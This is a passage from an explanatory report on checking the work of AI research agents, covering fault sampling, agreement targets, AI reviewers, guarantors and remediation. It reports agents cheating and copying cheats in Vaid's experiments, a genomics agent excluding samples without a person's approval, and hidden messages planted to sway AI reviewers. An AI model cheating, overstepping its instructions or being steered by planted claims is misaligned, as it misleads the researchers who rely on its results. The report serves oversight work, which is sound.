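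Clumped faults raise the number again. Suppose 5% of outputs are still faulty, but all the faults come from a tenth of the agents, and half of each such agent's outputs are bad. For convenience, the reviewer takes ten outputs from each agent she visits, and she catches 60% of faults. For each output of a bad agent, she has a 30% chance of finding a fault, so the chance that all ten look clean is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The chance that a randomly chosen agent shows her no fault is therefore

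0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.903

To have more than a 95% chance of finding a fault, she needs to check 300 outputs, ten from each of 30 agents. If she stopped at 100 outputs from ten agents, her chance would be only 64%, because there is a good chance that none of the ten is a bad agent.

The reviewer can fix this by spreading the sample across agents. Checking one output from each of 99 agents again gives a 95% chance, though she needs time to understand each new agent. If agents copy from one another, she should also spread the sample across teams and shared folders, since 99 agents that use the same folder may all have the same fault.

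Reviewers can easily read too much into a sample with no faults. If a reviewer who misses nothing finds no faults in 59 outputs, she can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 5%. But at a rate just below 5%, the genomics agent's 900 runs could still include more than 40 faulty ones. Sampling measures how reliable an agent is, but it doesn't catch faults in the outputs nobody sampled, which people may still rely on.

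Each high-stakes result therefore needs a full check. These results include any that help to choose a patient's treatment, set a safety limit or support the main claim of a paper. Few outputs are used in these ways, so the work is manageable. For example, the genomics agent's 900 runs lead to four papers. If a full check of the analyses behind one paper takes two days, all four take eight days, whereas checking a sample of 299 outputs at an hour each takes more than seven weeks of full-time work.

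### A target of 95% agreement

An institution could regularly compare an agent's judgements with those of experts. Fox and Ambulos (2026), in *From Core Facility to Collaborative Partner*, propose this for core facilities, the shared laboratories that do sequencing, imaging and similar work for a whole university. They set a target of at least 95% agreement with expert review and want people to revalidate an agent whose performance slips. They don't report that any agent has reached the target.

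Agreement with experts can also be a misleading measure. If 95 of every 100 sequencing samples are good, an agent that approves every sample will agree with the experts 95% of the time and catch none of the bad ones. A facility should therefore report separately how many bad samples the agent caught and how many good ones it rejected.

Under the sampling formula, a facility needs 59 comparisons without a disagreement to be 95% confident that the true rate of agreement is at least 95%. If there is one disagreement, it needs 93 comparisons in total. The experts' own judgements also vary, so it would help to have two experts grade some of the same samples. If they agree only 90% of the time, a 95% target for the agent makes little sense.

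### Review by other AI systems

AI reviewers can read every run record, which no human team would have time to do. One of Vaid's experiments gives strong evidence in their favour. An AI reviewer read the code that other agents had submitted and approved only one of 172 cheats, although it used the same model as the agents it was checking. However, the cheats were visible in the code and broke an explicit rule. A reviewer judging whether an agent had a good reason to drop a sample has neither visible evidence in the code nor an explicit rule to rely on.

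Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading either. Other agents could still see them in the shared record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing one.

The main weakness of AI reviewers is that they may share the agent's errors, as Ghanem and Al-Bander's estimate, described earlier, suggests. The two agents whose agreement reassured the developer may also have made the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seemed. Another problem, which Hong found in Epoch's tests, is that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

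People can also manipulate AI reviewers. Luo and colleagues cite a report of researchers who hid messages in their papers to win favourable AI reviews, and they worry that AI scientist systems could learn similar tricks. The genomics agent's summary might say, for example, "a statistician has already approved this exclusion". A reviewer that accepted this claim would have no reason to look further, so it should check such claims against the log server.

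It makes sense for an AI reviewer, preferably built on a different model from the agent's, to read all the logs and code with specific questions, such as "Did any run exclude a sample?" People would then check what it flags and a random sample of what it passes. Without that sample, nobody would learn what the AI reviewer misses. In the earlier example of 900 runs, it passed 608, of which ten (1.6%) were faulty. A careful person would need to read roughly 150 to 200 of the passed runs to have a good chance of finding a faulty one.

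### The proposed AI guarantor

Someone still has to decide when the checks are sufficient. This could be the AI guarantor that Hosseini and colleagues propose to address the responsibility gap.

As the genomics agent's owner, Helen Marsh answers for the agent, including its access and its expiry date. A paper's guarantor would instead answer for the results in the paper, which might come from three agents with three owners. Before submission, the guarantor could sign a short statement of which runs the paper relies on, who checked them and how, and what nobody checked. This would make it harder for five co-authors each to assume that one of the others had looked at the code.

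Like an owner, a guarantor may be unable to check everything an agent does. A guarantor who understands machine learning, for example, may not know whether a gene list makes biological sense. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that researchers who hand their work to agents may lose the skills they need to verify it, and that agents may eventually produce knowledge that no human can verify. They suggest that people might label AI-generated knowledge as provisional, as they do preprints. A guarantor should be able to apply that label or refuse to sign, because otherwise her signature adds little.

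Fox and Ambulos describe a similar job in more detail. Their scientific project managers would have PhDs and review every AI output before it reaches a researcher. They also suggest that, with AI support, each manager could handle 30–50% more projects. With 50% more, each project would get a third less of the manager's time. That could work if the time saved comes from scheduling and drafting, but the facility can't safely shorten the reviewing. The proposal also allows "minimal" oversight of routine quality-control reports, which fits poorly with its rule that a manager reviews every output.

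### After a reviewer finds a fault

The January review of the genomics agent found a run in which the agent excluded a sample after waiting twenty minutes for a reply. The review addressed the instructions given to the agent, but someone also has to check the agent's results.

Marsh should first stop the laboratory from using or sharing any result that might be affected. She then needs a precise description of the fault, such as "since October, the agent has excluded samples although nobody had answered its questions". A person had to read run records to notice the first case, but software can search for the rest, and might, for example, find nine among the 300 or so runs since October. The search should cover every run in that period, not just another sample of runs, because faults tend to cluster.

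The links in the agent's entry show which papers used those nine runs. Suppose two did. Somebody puts the excluded samples back and reruns both analyses:

- In a published paper, the list shrinks from 184 genes to 179 and the conclusion stands. Marsh sends the journal a correction with the new list.
- In a paper under review, the list shrinks from 140 genes to 35 and the main claim disappears. Marsh withdraws the submission. If the journal had already published it, she would ask for a retraction.

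If the laboratory can't rerun an analysis because the records are gone, it should tell the journal so, instead of assuming that the result still holds. It should also write to anyone it sent the lists to, since they may never see the journal's notice.

If the agent does the reruns, somebody has to check them in full. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the whole output again each time an agent fixed something, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

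Other agents may have read the faulty lists too, and a warning label on a bad file is not enough to stop them from copying it. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. The timing of a warning also mattered. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. Vaid didn't test removing a cheat from the shared record, but it still seems wise to move a faulty file to where agents can't read it and keep a copy for auditors.

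Agents that have already used the file should start again in a new session. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents given their first problem with an empty record. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Finally, Marsh records the incident in the agent's entry and changes the expected behaviour from "asks before excluding a sample" to "never excludes a sample without a person's reply". The security office can use the register to find other agents with similar instructions and warn their owners. The laboratory can also add the case to its set of test analyses, so that the next version of the agent must handle an unanswered question correctly before anyone relies on its results.
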